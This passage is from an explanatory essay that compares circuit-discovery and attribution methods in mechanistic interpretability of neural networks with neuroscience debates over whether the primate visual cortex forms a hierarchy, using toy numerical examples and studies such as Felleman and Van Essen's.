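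At each node, ACDC tests the incoming edges one by one. It replaces the value that arrives along an edge with the value from the corrupted prompt, reruns the model, and measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the full model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. ACDC removes the edge for good if

divergence with the edge cut − divergence before the cut < τ

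The circuit consists of the edges that remain after pruning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares pruning to clearing out a vast tangle of cables.

On the date task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. The agreement is impressive, but those researchers had used the same kind of patching, so any mechanism that patching can't detect would be missing from both lists. Conmy and colleagues themselves warn that the circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

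On the toy network, ACDC runs with τ = 0.5 and the absolute change in y as the divergence. Cutting the edge from *b* to y changes y by 0.8, cutting *a* to y changes it by 1, and cutting *a* to *b* changes it by 0.8, so ACDC keeps all three. It then removes the edge from x to *a*, because cutting it changes y by only 0.2. The final circuit contains the whole mechanism but has no connection to the input.

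A different metric gives a different circuit. Suppose that a higher y counts as better performance and ACDC keeps only edges whose removal would lower y. Cutting *b* off from y raises the output from 0.2 to 1, so ACDC removes *b*. The remaining circuit runs from x through *a* to y, and its output is five times the real one. Something similar happened with GPT-2 small's name-completion task, where certain heads make the right name less likely. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with the margin for the right name as its metric, it never recovered those heads. With KL divergence, it recovered them, but only at very small thresholds.

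The order of the tests can also affect which parts ACDC keeps. If two parts do the same job and either is enough, ACDC discards the one it tests first and keeps the other. No single replacement value always works best. On two tiny transformers that implement known programs, ACDC did badly with values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros, despite the objection to using zeros.

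Many circuit searches also assume that a circuit is the same at every token position, as *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out. Such a search can't describe an attention head that does one job at the subject of a sentence and another at the verb.

### Gradients in place of experiments

Patching is expensive. By Kramár and colleagues' count, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, 2.7 billion neuron nodes, and each one needs its own run. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate based on slopes:

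estimated effect of n = (n's reference value − n's current value) × (slope of L with respect to n)

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every node for a pair of prompts, but this requires the additional assumption that L changes linearly as *n* moves from one value to the other. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that this linear approximation can miss critical interactions between components.

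The toy network is linear, so the estimates are exact: −0.2 for *a* and 0.8 for *b*. If the route through *b* were slightly curved, so that the slope overstated its effect by 25 percent, the estimated effect of *a* would be 1 − 1 = 0, and *a* would drop to the bottom of the ranking. For a part with only one route, the same error would make the estimate 25 percent too large, which hardly matters.

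Kramár and colleagues found misses of this kind in Pythia-12B, an open language model. They divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, a ratio that is 5 for *a* in the toy network. For three of the neurons that attribution patching underrated most, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. Opposing routes to the output probably explain the first two misses, but the third neuron has no direct effect to cancel.

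Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the slope calculation once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the results. In the toy network, blocking *b* leaves *a* with a score of 1. This moves *a* back up the list, but the nodes at the top are then checked by real patching, which again gives *a* a score of 0.2. Kramár and colleagues treat the patching result as the correct value for their estimates to match. GradDrop can therefore recover a node whose slope-based score is too low, but not one whose effects really do cancel.

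They also found that cancellation often depends on the particular pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces the problem. Even on a single pair, the improved method missed only a small minority of nodes.

Slopes also fail at flat spots. For example, f(x) = min(x, 1) has zero slope at x = 2, so attribution patching predicts that setting x to 0 would change nothing, but the output would fall from 1 to 0. Attention weights often have such flat spots, and Kramár and colleagues handle them by recomputing the weights exactly before using any slopes.

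Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, takes a more general approach. It averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For min(x, 1) with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, which is the correct change in output. When there are several inputs, their scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

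Completeness guarantees what the scores add up to, but it doesn't show how the network produced that total. Integrated gradients gives x a score of 0.2 in the toy network, and it would give x the same score in a network that only multiplies its input by 0.2.

### Attribution graphs

Every method described so far can use attention heads and neurons as its units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argue that these are poor units because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The Anthropic team instead trains a large set of new units, called features, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs.

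The tool they train is a cross-layer transcoder. Its features at layer ℓ read the residual stream there:

features at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc × stream at layer ℓ)

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each feature can then write to the MLP output of its own layer and of all later layers, so the reconstructed output at layer ℓ is a sum over all layers *k* up to ℓ:

reconstructed MLP output at ℓ = Σₖ W_dec(k→ℓ) × features at layer k

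Transcoder training penalizes both reconstruction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active at a typical token. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with this transcoder and call the result the replacement model. On prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, the replacement model's top token matched the original's about half the time.

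Half isn't enough to explain a particular answer, so researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, copy its attention patterns and normalization factors, and hold these fixed. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. The local model then matches the original exactly, but this isn't evidence for the features, because the error terms would make up the difference however bad the transcoder was.

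With attention and normalization frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear, and the graph's edges are easy to define:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens and the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, keeping only the nodes that most influence the output. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20 percent.

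One of their graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route works out the last digit, others estimate the size of the sum, and they combine near the end to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, getting only the last digit wrong. The search can therefore find routes that run side by side, not just a single chain of steps, provided that they all lead forward through the model.

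If *a* and *b* in the toy network each have their own feature, an attribution graph shows both routes to y, one worth 1 and the other −0.8. The pruning step can use the absolute values of the edges, so that opposing routes add up instead of cancelling and *a* stays in the graph. This improves on a single score of 0.2.

Freezing attention is a serious limitation, however. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model continues with "Sally". Attention finds the earlier "Sally" because that word came after "Aunt", but the graph shows only that "Sally" in the input leads to "Sally" in the output. Ameisen and colleagues say that cases like this can make their graphs essentially useless. They had the same trouble with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the graph omitted the step of recognizing the right year. Kamath, Ameisen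 and colleagues (2025) later developed a way to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

Error terms are another gap, since they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can't trace what caused them. When a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and recognizing a familiar name switches them off. To explain why the model answers, a researcher may need to know what switched those features off, and has to add them to the graph by hand.

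Even a complete graph could describe the wrong mechanism, because the transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs and may compute them by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the influencing feature. One layer after a change, the original model and the local replacement model responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short stretches of a mechanism than for long ones.

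A graph also covers only one prompt. The weights between features are the same for every prompt, but many of them connect features that are never active together, so a single diagram for all prompts is hard to read. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since replicated and extended the method, according to a joint page on Neuronpedia.

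### What happens when features cross layers

Cross-layer features relax the assumption that each layer is a separate stage. If several consecutive layers strengthen the same signal, one feature can represent their combined effect. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a graph with a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature strengthened each other through the later layers. The shorter graph didn't show this interaction, which is the closest a single forward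 pass can come to a loop. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model really works this way, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it.

The same merging could hide the routes in the toy network. The penalty on active features is lower for one feature that writes 1 at the first layer and −0.8 at the next than for two separate features. The edge from a cross-layer feature sums everything the feature writes along the way, so the graph would show a single edge of 0.2.

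### Scoring whole paths

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, avoid this by giving a score to each complete route from input to output. They start from integrated gradients. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all the paths between them, and each path's term is the product of the slopes along it. They integrate each term separately:

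contribution of a path = ∫₀¹ (input's change from baseline) × (product of the slopes along the path) dα

The toy network has two paths from x to y. The path through *a* alone scores 1 and the path through both *a* and *b* scores −0.8, for a total of 0.2. Adding the scores of all the paths through a neuron gives that neuron's contribution, and adding the scores of all the paths in the network gives the full change in the output.

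Patching paths one at a time can give scores that don't add up to the output. Suppose a network computes p + q − pq, and p and q are both 1, so the output is 1. Each input reaches the output directly and also through the product. Removing a direct path lowers the output by 1. Removing either path through the product raises it by 1, because the product is zero if either factor is zero. The four scores are therefore 1, 1, −1 and −1, which add up to 0 instead of 1. Liu and colleagues' method gives each path through the product −0.5, so the total matches the output.

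Their main test used a small network for reading handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They looked for a "silent" neuron, one that is active but contributes little, and chose one in the first layer that responds to images of a 3 but barely affects the score for "3". They measured all 16,384 paths from the neuron through the next two layers and found that its effect was small because large positive and negative totals nearly cancelled, not because its connections to the score were weak. The totals were about as large as in cases where the same neuron had a strong net effect.

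They tested the scores by patching all of the neuron's positive paths together and, separately, all of its negative ones. Each intervention changed the output by about as much as the scores predicted. Researchers can therefore intervene on the opposing routes, which are more than an artifact of the scoring method.

To see how often contributions cancel, they compared the gross total (all contributions, ignoring their signs) with the net total for every neuron in the first layer. The ratio of gross to net was roughly three times as large for paths as for single connections, and the result was nearly the same in three networks trained from different random starting points. Some increase was inevitable, because splitting a sum into finer pieces can reveal opposite signs but never hide them, so the new finding is the size of the increase.

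Cancellation can serve a purpose in biological networks. Liu and colleagues explain that the retina sharpens edges by using inhibition to cancel excitation wherever the light is uniform. A method that scores only net effects would find nothing in the uniform regions, even though the cancellation there makes the edges stand out. In a model of the mouse retina, they found that the strongest inhibitory paths ran into the same cell types as the strongest excitatory ones.

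The number of paths through a network grows exponentially with its depth, so Liu and colleagues use a search that calculates an upper limit on the strength of every unfinished path and always extends the most promising one. In a 12-layer network with about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths, it found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop. But its speed isn't guaranteed in the worst case, and its memory needs are a serious obstacle. A single table of neuron-to-neuron slopes between two layers of GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. For a vision transformer, they limited the search to paths between pairs of attention heads in two chosen layers.

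Paths aren't necessarily easier to understand than neurons. In a digit network with over a billion paths, fewer than 0.1 percent of the paths accounted for half of the output, compared with nearly 10 percent of the neurons in a layer. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that the computation is sparser at the level of paths. But 0.1 percent of a billion paths is a million, while 10 percent of 128 neurons is about 13, few enough for a person to study in an afternoon.

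The method still assumes a feedforward network, a baseline and a list of units for the paths to run through. A different list would change the paths and the amount of cancellation.

### Where the parts come from

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that the list of a model's parts shouldn't come from its architecture, because "the fundamental units of computation are functional, not architectural". They infer this from two observations. Engineers can often spread a computation over more layers or squeeze it into fewer without changing its result, so the number of layers is an implementation choice. Researchers have also found circuits that cross layers.

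If that is right, a search over heads and neurons can't represent a unit that spans several heads or makes up only part of one, and more patching won't fix this. Separate transcoders for each layer solve part of the problem, but each has to match its own MLP, so they can't treat a pattern that spans several MLPs as one unit. Cross-layer transcoders can, but a feature that stands in for pieces of several MLPs no longer corresponds to any one of them, which makes it harder to say where in the original model something happens.

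Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that networks don't naturally divide into their architectural components, but they also criticize learned features. When researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features a dictionary learns also depend on the text used to train it, which makes them harder to treat as the model's basic units.

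A more basic reply to Gauderis and colleagues is that every decomposition, including theirs, has to start from some parts. Their framework describes a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, and nobody can explain what the boxes do before choosing where to draw them. Among the diagrams that reproduce the model's behaviour closely enough, they choose the one that takes the fewest bits to write down.

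In one worked example, a small classifier identifies an animal and its colour from 64 inputs. Each number in the model takes 8 bits to describe, and each box or wire takes 16. Drawn as one big box, the model takes 2,096 bits. Split into three boxes that share some information, it takes 1,824. Removing an unnecessary connection between the animal and colour parts reduces this to 1,744, so the diagram with the cleanest separation takes the fewest bits.

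The result depends on how many bits are assigned to each box or wire. At 80 bits each instead of 16, the single big box takes 3 × 80 + 2,048 = 2,288 bits and the separated diagram takes 9 × 80 + 1,600 = 2,320. The single box now has the shorter description, so the animal and colour parts are no longer separate units. Gauderis and colleagues accept that the complexity of an explanation depends on who is reading it, so this doesn't refute their framework. But anyone using the framework has to choose a description language instead of choosing the parts directly.

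Intervention can rule out some of the choices. The toy network could be written as a single part, y = 0.2x, which is shorter than the original three equations and correct for every input. But only the three equations predict that silencing *b* raises the output from 0.2 to 1, so they describe the network better.

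## Is the brain's visual system a hierarchy?

Neuroscientists face a similar choice between descriptions when they arrange the brain's visual areas into levels. In the macaque monkey, these areas are dozens of patches of cortex that respond to what the eyes see. Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and most of them enter the cortex at an area called V1. From there they spread to other areas. In *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, Felleman and Van Essen (1991) counted 305 reported connections among 32 areas, or 31 percent of the 992 that would exist if every area sent one to every other. They sorted the areas into ten levels, and their diagram became the best-known picture of hierarchy in the brain.

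### How Felleman and Van Essen assigned the levels

Felleman and Van Essen's evidence came from tracers, substances that travel along nerve fibres after anatomists inject them into one area. Some tracers show where the area's outgoing connections end, and others show which cells send connections to it. Felleman and Van Essen classified each connection by which of the cortex's six layers it starts and ends in.

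| Type of connection | Where it starts | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending | Mostly in the upper layers, or in both upper and deep | Mostly in layer 4 |
| Lateral | In both upper and deep layers | In all layers about equally |
| Descending | Mostly in the deep layers, or in both upper and deep | Mostly outside layer 4 |

An earlier version of the rule required every ascending connection to start mostly in the upper layers. Then anatomists found a few that start in both upper and deep layers but still end in layer 4. Felleman and Van Essen relaxed the rule, reasoning that the important question was whether some revised set of criteria would give a consistent hierarchy. That is a sensible way to handle messy data, but it means the hope of finding a hierarchy helped shape the criteria.

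They then combined the pairs. An area had to sit above any area that sends it ascending connections, below any area that sends it descending ones, and level with any area it connects to laterally. V1 has nothing below it, so it went on level 1, and V2, which has only V1 below it, went on level 2. They worked upwards in this way, choosing the lowest position when the data allowed several. Three relationships still conflicted with the finished diagram, and every rearrangement they tried produced more conflicts.

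An area's level therefore isn't its number of steps from the eye, although Hilgetag and Goulas note that many people assume it is. V1 connects directly to both V2, on level 2, and MT, an area on level 5 that responds to motion. V1 also connects directly to V3, which connects directly to two areas on level 10, so a signal can get from the bottom of the diagram to the top by passing through only V3.

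Felleman and Van Essen thought that signals travel down the hierarchy as well as up. Of the 305 connections, 242 form pairs that run in both directions between the same two areas, which was enough for them to rule out a strictly serial scheme. By "hierarchical" they meant any scheme with well-defined levels. They also considered that the visual system might be a heterarchy, which has no such levels, and compared this to an organization in which one person outranks another on one committee but not on the next.

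### Many orderings fit equally well

Many orderings of the visual areas fit the anatomical constraints better than the ten-level diagram of 1991. Reid, Krumnack and colleagues, in *Optimization of cortical hierarchies with continuous scales and ranges*, put the number of possible orderings at around 10³⁷. Hilgetag, O'Neill and Young (1996), in *Indeterminate organization of the visual system*, scored orderings by the number of constraints they violated and used a computer to search for those with the fewest violations. The 1991 diagram has eight violations. The search found at least 150,000 orderings with six, and only the limits of the computer kept it from finding more. Hilgetag and Goulas speak of hundreds of thousands of such orderings.

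Four areas are enough to show how this happens. Suppose that A sends ascending connections to B and C, that B and C both send ascending connections to D, and that nothing connects B and C. The data require A to be below B and C, and both of them to be below D. Three orderings meet every requirement:

- A, then B and C on the same level, then D
- A, B, C, D
- A, C, B, D

None of these arrangements has any violations, so counting violations can't separate them. More tracer injections wouldn't help either, since they would only confirm that B and C aren't connected. Preferring the lowest position, as Felleman and Van Essen did, would put B and C on the same level, but this is a convention for drawing the diagram and not a fact about the areas.

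The number of possible orderings grows quickly with the number of unconnected areas. Three such areas between A and D can go in 13 orders, counting ties, and five can go in 541. Two separate groups of five would give 541 × 541 = 292,681 orderings, so ten undecided areas out of 32 could produce the whole problem. In the real data, many pairs of areas have no known connection, or have one whose direction the layers don't reveal. But missing data can't be the whole explanation, because Reid and colleagues report that the number of equally good orderings stayed large even when the 1996 search treated every unknown connection as present.

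The four-area example has no violations, so it can't explain the six that remain. They could come from a circle like McCulloch's, with A below B, B below C, and C below A. Three different orderings fit such a circle with only one violation each. A real circle would be good evidence against a single ranking, but measurement errors would also produce violations, and Hilgetag and Goulas think most of the six have plausible resolutions.

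V1 and V2 stayed at the bottom in all of the best solutions the search found, but the positions of many higher areas varied a great deal. Similarly, in the four-area example, A is always lowest and D always highest, and only the order of B and C is open. The data determine only part of the order, but the diagram gives every area a definite position without showing which positions the data determine.

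Reid and colleagues tried to narrow the choice by allowing an area's height *h* to be any number, not just a whole one. Each connection from area *u* to area *v* has a permitted range for the difference in height:

x ≤ h(v) − h(u) ≤ y

If no set of heights satisfies all the ranges, a program finds the heights with the smallest total deviation. Under the original criteria, the program's solution had 9 violations, while the 1991 diagram had 12. These numbers are higher than the earlier six and eight because Reid and colleagues set up the constraints differently. They then tried ten sets of refined ranges. V1 was always at the bottom, and AITd, an area near the front of the temporal lobe, was always at the top, although it is not on the top level of the 1991 diagram.

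Even with continuous heights, several hierarchies can fit equally well. Suppose every ascending connection in the four-area example must rise by at least 1, with A at 0 and D at 3. Then B and C can each be anywhere from 1 to 2 without any deviation, but the program will return only one number for each. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that their solution under the original criteria may not be unique.

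*Anatomy of hierarchy* accepts that the visual system has a strong hierarchical order but says that a measure of distance is missing. One candidate is the share of a connection's cells that lie in the upper layers, which could indicate how far up or down the connection goes as well as its direction. When Reid and colleagues used these shares directly as distances, the resulting heights often disagreed with the original shares, especially for areas near the top. They suspect that researchers can compare the shares within one tracer experiment but not between experiments.

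### Response times fit a different ordering

If the ten levels were stages of processing, areas on lower levels should respond first. *Signal Timing Across the Macaque Visual System* (Schmolesky et al., 1998) measured when individual neurons in anaesthetized monkeys began to respond to flashed stimuli. V1 responded before any other cortical area. V3, MT, MST and the frontal eye field responded next, all at about the same time, although they are on levels 3, 5, 7 and 8. V2, on level 2, responded after them.

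Hilgetag and Goulas argue that people expected the wrong thing from the diagram. They arranged the same areas by the smallest number of connections between each area and the eye. This arrangement has far fewer levels, and areas that respond almost simultaneously share a level, with the frontal eye field as the only exception. They also describe a 2001 simulation, which Hilgetag worked on, that gave model neurons the known connections between areas and treated forward and backward connections the same. It reproduced the measured response times nearly perfectly.

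The number of steps from V1 doesn't fully predict when an area responds. V2 and MT are both one step from V1, but MT responds earlier. Part of the reason is probably that MT receives most of its input from the faster of two pathways from the eye, which Schmolesky and colleagues found to be 17 milliseconds ahead by the time the signals reach the thalamus. Still, the number of steps predicts timing far better than the layers in which connections start and end. The poor match with timing is therefore a problem for the hierarchy based on cortical layers, but not for the one based on the sequence of connections.

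The sorting by cortical layer must reflect something, since more than 300 connections fit it with so few exceptions. Hilgetag and Goulas attribute it to a gradient in the tissue. V1 has densely packed neurons and sharply distinct layers, and both features fade gradually along the gradient. Connections from areas with sharper layers to areas with blurrier ones tend to start in the upper layers, and connections in the opposite direction tend to start in the deep layers. Sorting areas by where their connections start therefore recovers the gradient. If this explanation is right, the ordering is real, but many people have misread it as a sequence of processing steps.

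Ranking areas by their influence on the network gives yet another result. Burnston and Haueis call this the "topological" approach in *Evolving Concepts of “Hierarchy” in Systems Neuroscience*. An area ranks higher the more central it is to the pattern of connections, regardless of what it represents. The simplest measure of centrality is the number of connections. V4, an area involved in colour and shape, has 39 connections in the 1991 data, the most of any area, while V1 has 16. V4 would be at the top of this ranking, though it is only on level 5 of the diagram.

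### Loops

Anatomy shows that the visual system contains loops, but these might do little more than adjust a result that a single upward pass has already produced. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution of core object recognition behavior*. They found hundreds of images in which people and monkeys could recognize the object but feedforward networks struggled. They then recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway for recognizing objects, while monkeys looked at these images and at easier ones. Object identity appeared in the neurons' activity about 30 milliseconds later for the hard images than for the easier ones.

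Feedforward networks also predicted this late activity poorly. The delay could mean that hard images need extra passes through a loop, but it could also mean that the signal takes a longer one-way route. Very deep feedforward networks and shallow networks with loops both predicted the late activity better than shallower feedforward networks did, so the experiment doesn't settle which kind of extra processing the brain uses.

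Kietzmann and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics of the human visual system*, recorded the magnetic fields produced by people's brains and tracked how several visual regions represented images during the first 300 milliseconds. Distinctions between object categories spread both forwards and backwards across the regions. Recurrent networks reproduced these changes clearly better than feedforward networks did, and the comparison was fairer because both had the same number of parameters. A feedforward network with more layers might do better, but it would need more parameters, or more tissue in a brain, to match what a recurrent network does by reusing the same parts.

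In mice, several orderings may operate at once. Barzegaran and Plomp (2022), in *Four concurrent feedforward and feedback networks with different roles in the visual cortical hierarchy*, analysed recordings from six cortical areas in awake animals. They separated the activity into a dominant feedforward network, a second feedforward network in a fast rhythm, and two feedback networks in slow rhythms. All four were active at the same time, and each had its own functional hierarchy. These networks are statistical patterns of influence, not separate sets of connections, but they are a reason to doubt that one ranking can describe all the signalling between the six areas.

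The task can change the order too. *What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?* (Rauss and Pourtois, 2013) describes an experiment by Kinchla and Wolfe in which people searched for a target letter in displays where many small letters formed one large letter. Whether people responded faster to the large letter or the small ones depended on the size of the display. Kinchla and Wolfe concluded that vision works "middle-out", starting with whatever information is easiest to get, rather than from the bottom up or the top down. Reaction times alone are little evidence of which brain areas were involved, but Rauss and Pourtois make a similar proposal about the brain. They think the visual system probably uses different hierarchies for different tasks, and that a fixed hierarchy is a useful simplification.

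Felleman himself became more sceptical. In a 2007 article with Hegdé, he argued that a hierarchical anatomy doesn't make visual processing hierarchical, and that even the anatomical hierarchy is clear-cut only as far as V4 and MT.

### Parallel routes and the heterarchy theory

Signals can also reach many areas in parallel. *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain* describes one chain from V1 to V2 to V4 for colour and another from V1 to V2 to MT for motion. But V1 also sends signals to several later areas in parallel, and some signals from the thalamus reach these areas without passing through V1. On this account, an area in the middle of a chain can produce its own finished perception without needing a last area to complete it.

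Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023) developed the point into the shallow brain hypothesis in *How deep is the brain?* Every cortical area, high or low, exchanges signals directly with structures beneath the cortex. They propose that the cortical hierarchy is real but works together with a massively parallel system of these short loops. Deep learning models usually leave such loops out, so an explanation of the brain modelled on a deep stack of layers would omit them too.

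*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* goes further and describes the whole neocortex as a heterarchy. The theory proposes that every cortical column learns models of whole objects by combining what its patch of the eye or skin senses with information about how that patch is moving. A column, the theory's basic unit, is a cylinder of tissue around half a millimetre wide that runs through all the layers. In the usual view, early areas detect simple features and only later ones recognize complete objects.

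Some of the theory's strongest anatomical evidence comes from connections between the senses. The first cortical areas for sight, hearing and touch connect directly with one another, and these connections look like descending ones in both directions. If the sender of a descending connection were always above the receiver, the visual area would be both above and below the auditory one, so these connections must have some other role. Other connections are partly hierarchical. Columns send commands in parallel to movement centres below the cortex, but a copy of each command also goes through the thalamus to the next area up.

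If each column can recognize objects by itself, as the theory holds, the ascending and descending connections need another explanation. The proposed explanation is that they let the brain learn how one object forms part of another. For example, one area might represent a logo and a higher area the mug it is printed on. Both are complete objects, so going up a level means moving from a part to a whole rather than from a feature to an object.

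The anatomical evidence for parallel routes is much stronger than the evidence for these proposed roles, which are predictions for future experiments to test. A tracer shows that a connection exists, but not what it carries or how much it matters. Felleman and Van Essen estimated that connections within the visual system differ in strength by a factor of a hundred or more, so a direct route to a higher area might be important or might hardly affect it.

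### The case for hierarchy

Some properties of neurons change from level to level much as we would expect in a hierarchy. Receptive fields, the parts of the visual scene that affect each neuron's activity, are tiny in V1 and grow through the later areas, until some neurons respond to nearly the whole visual field. Neurons in later areas also respond to more complex features. Felleman and Van Essen noted that many cells in V2, but none known in V1, respond to the illusory edges that people see in certain drawings. Some cells in MT follow the motion of a whole pattern instead of its separate lines, and some in the inferior temporal cortex respond to faces.

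Hubel and Wiesel had suggested in 1962 how a sequence of connections could produce such changes. Suppose that three simple cells, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, each detect a vertical edge at a different place. A complex cell that receives input from all three and computes

c = max(s₁, s₂, s₃)

responds to a vertical edge at any of those places. Its receptive field is larger than theirs, and its response no longer depends on the edge's exact position. If later cells combine the outputs of several complex cells, they can respond to corners or shapes, and so on upwards. The sequence explains both trends at once, and neither loops nor parallel routes would prevent it from working.

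However, species closely related to primates may have fewer distinct stages. In *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew*, Lanfranchi, Wekselblatt and colleagues (2025) recorded from many areas of the cortex and thalamus while awake tree shrews looked at a large set of images. They still found a hierarchy, but a compressed one.

Layered artificial networks provide another argument for a hierarchy. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) used a network that had learned only to categorize objects, without any brain data. Its top layer predicted about half of the explainable variation in the responses of inferior temporal neurons, and its middle layers predicted V4 responses better than the top layer did. The order of the network's layers thus roughly matched the order of the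 brain's visual areas, which is hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

A network can accurately predict activity in the brain's visual areas without learning a hierarchy. St-Yves and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on brain scans of people looking at images. One network used a single stack of layers to predict activity in V1, V2, V3 and V4 together. Another had a separate branch for each area, so it could develop a hierarchy but didn't have to. Both predicted the activity accurately, but only the single stack learned hierarchical representations.

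The success of layered networks is therefore weaker evidence for a hierarchy than it seemed, at least in V1 to V4, because a network without a hierarchy can succeed too. But this result doesn't show that the brain lacks a hierarchy. Brain scans of this kind track blood flow over seconds, so they can't show which area was active a few hundredths of a second before another. Receptive fields and the Hubel and Wiesel mechanism remain the better evidence, and they support a hierarchy of features in the early and middle visual areas more clearly than a single ranking of all 32 areas.

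### Checking whether an ordering is unique

In *A hierarchy index for networks in the brain reveals a complex entangled organizational structure*, Pathak, Menon and Sinha (2023) looked for levels without using cortical layers or any other information about the areas. They defined a hierarchy index that is highest when connections are densest between neighbouring levels. A program searches for the arrangement with the highest index by starting from one arrangement and moving areas between levels, or merging, splitting or swapping the levels themselves. It can't try every arrangement, because 200 brain regions can go into ten levels in more than 10¹⁹³ ways.

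They first tested the program on artificial networks whose levels they already knew. It recovered the levels very accurately when nearly all connections ran between neighbouring levels, but accuracy fell once other connections were more than about a tenth as dense as those. They also ran it 1,000 times on a network of the whole macaque brain. The levels and their order were largely the same each time, which is much better evidence of a definite order than a single run would be.

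But the order they found is very different from the 1991 diagram. It has 16 levels, although no two regions are more than eight steps apart because many connections link distant levels. The sequence starts and ends in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while the occipital lobe, which contains V1, is on levels 11 to 13. Reversing the sequence would leave every level with the same neighbours, so a measure based on connections between neighbours can't determine which end is the top. The regions also form clusters with dense internal connections, and each cluster has its own sequence of levels. Pathak and colleagues interpret these as parallel streams that the brain later combines.

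Any procedure that searches for the best ordering will return one, even for a network with random connections. Researchers can test whether the ordering reflects the network's structure by collecting all the equally good solutions and keeping only what they have in common, such as the position of V1 in the 1996 search. They can also run the same procedure on networks that have no levels and see how convincing the output looks. The same precautions apply to artificial networks such as BERT, where the "expected layer" assigns a depth even to a task that isn't handled at any particular depth.

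## What can lesions and recordings show about where a function lies?

Even a reliable ordering of the brain's areas would not show what each area does. Neuroscientists infer this mainly from what people and animals lose after damage to part of the brain, and from which neurons change their activity with what the animal sees or does. Interpretability researchers rely on similar evidence when they ablate part of a network or fit a probe to it, but neuroscientists have had much longer to learn how such evidence can mislead.

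### From Broca to Lashley

In 1861, the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had understood speech but could say almost nothing except "tan". Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that speech depends on that region. Later in the century, the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson warned that "localization of a symptom is not localization of a function" (quoted in Nazarova and Blagovechtchenski, 2015, *Modern Brain Mapping*). Damage to a region can stop a function that the region doesn't itself produce, just as cutting a lamp's cord puts out the light.

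The same confusion can arise without any damage. Nazarova and Blagovechtchenski point out that some cells in the motor cortex connect to the motor neurons of several muscles, even in different segments of a limb. The area that researchers often describe as representing one muscle therefore includes cells that also connect to the motor neurons of others. Maps of these areas still help surgeons plan operations.

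In the first half of the twentieth century, the American psychologist Karl Lashley tried to find where the brain stores a memory. He trained rats to run mazes, removed pieces of their cortex and tested them again. How much the rats forgot depended more on the amount of cortex removed than on its location. The memory might have been spread over the whole cortex. But a rat can learn a maze by sight, touch and smell, so it might instead have had several memories, each in a different place, and larger lesions would have destroyed more of them.

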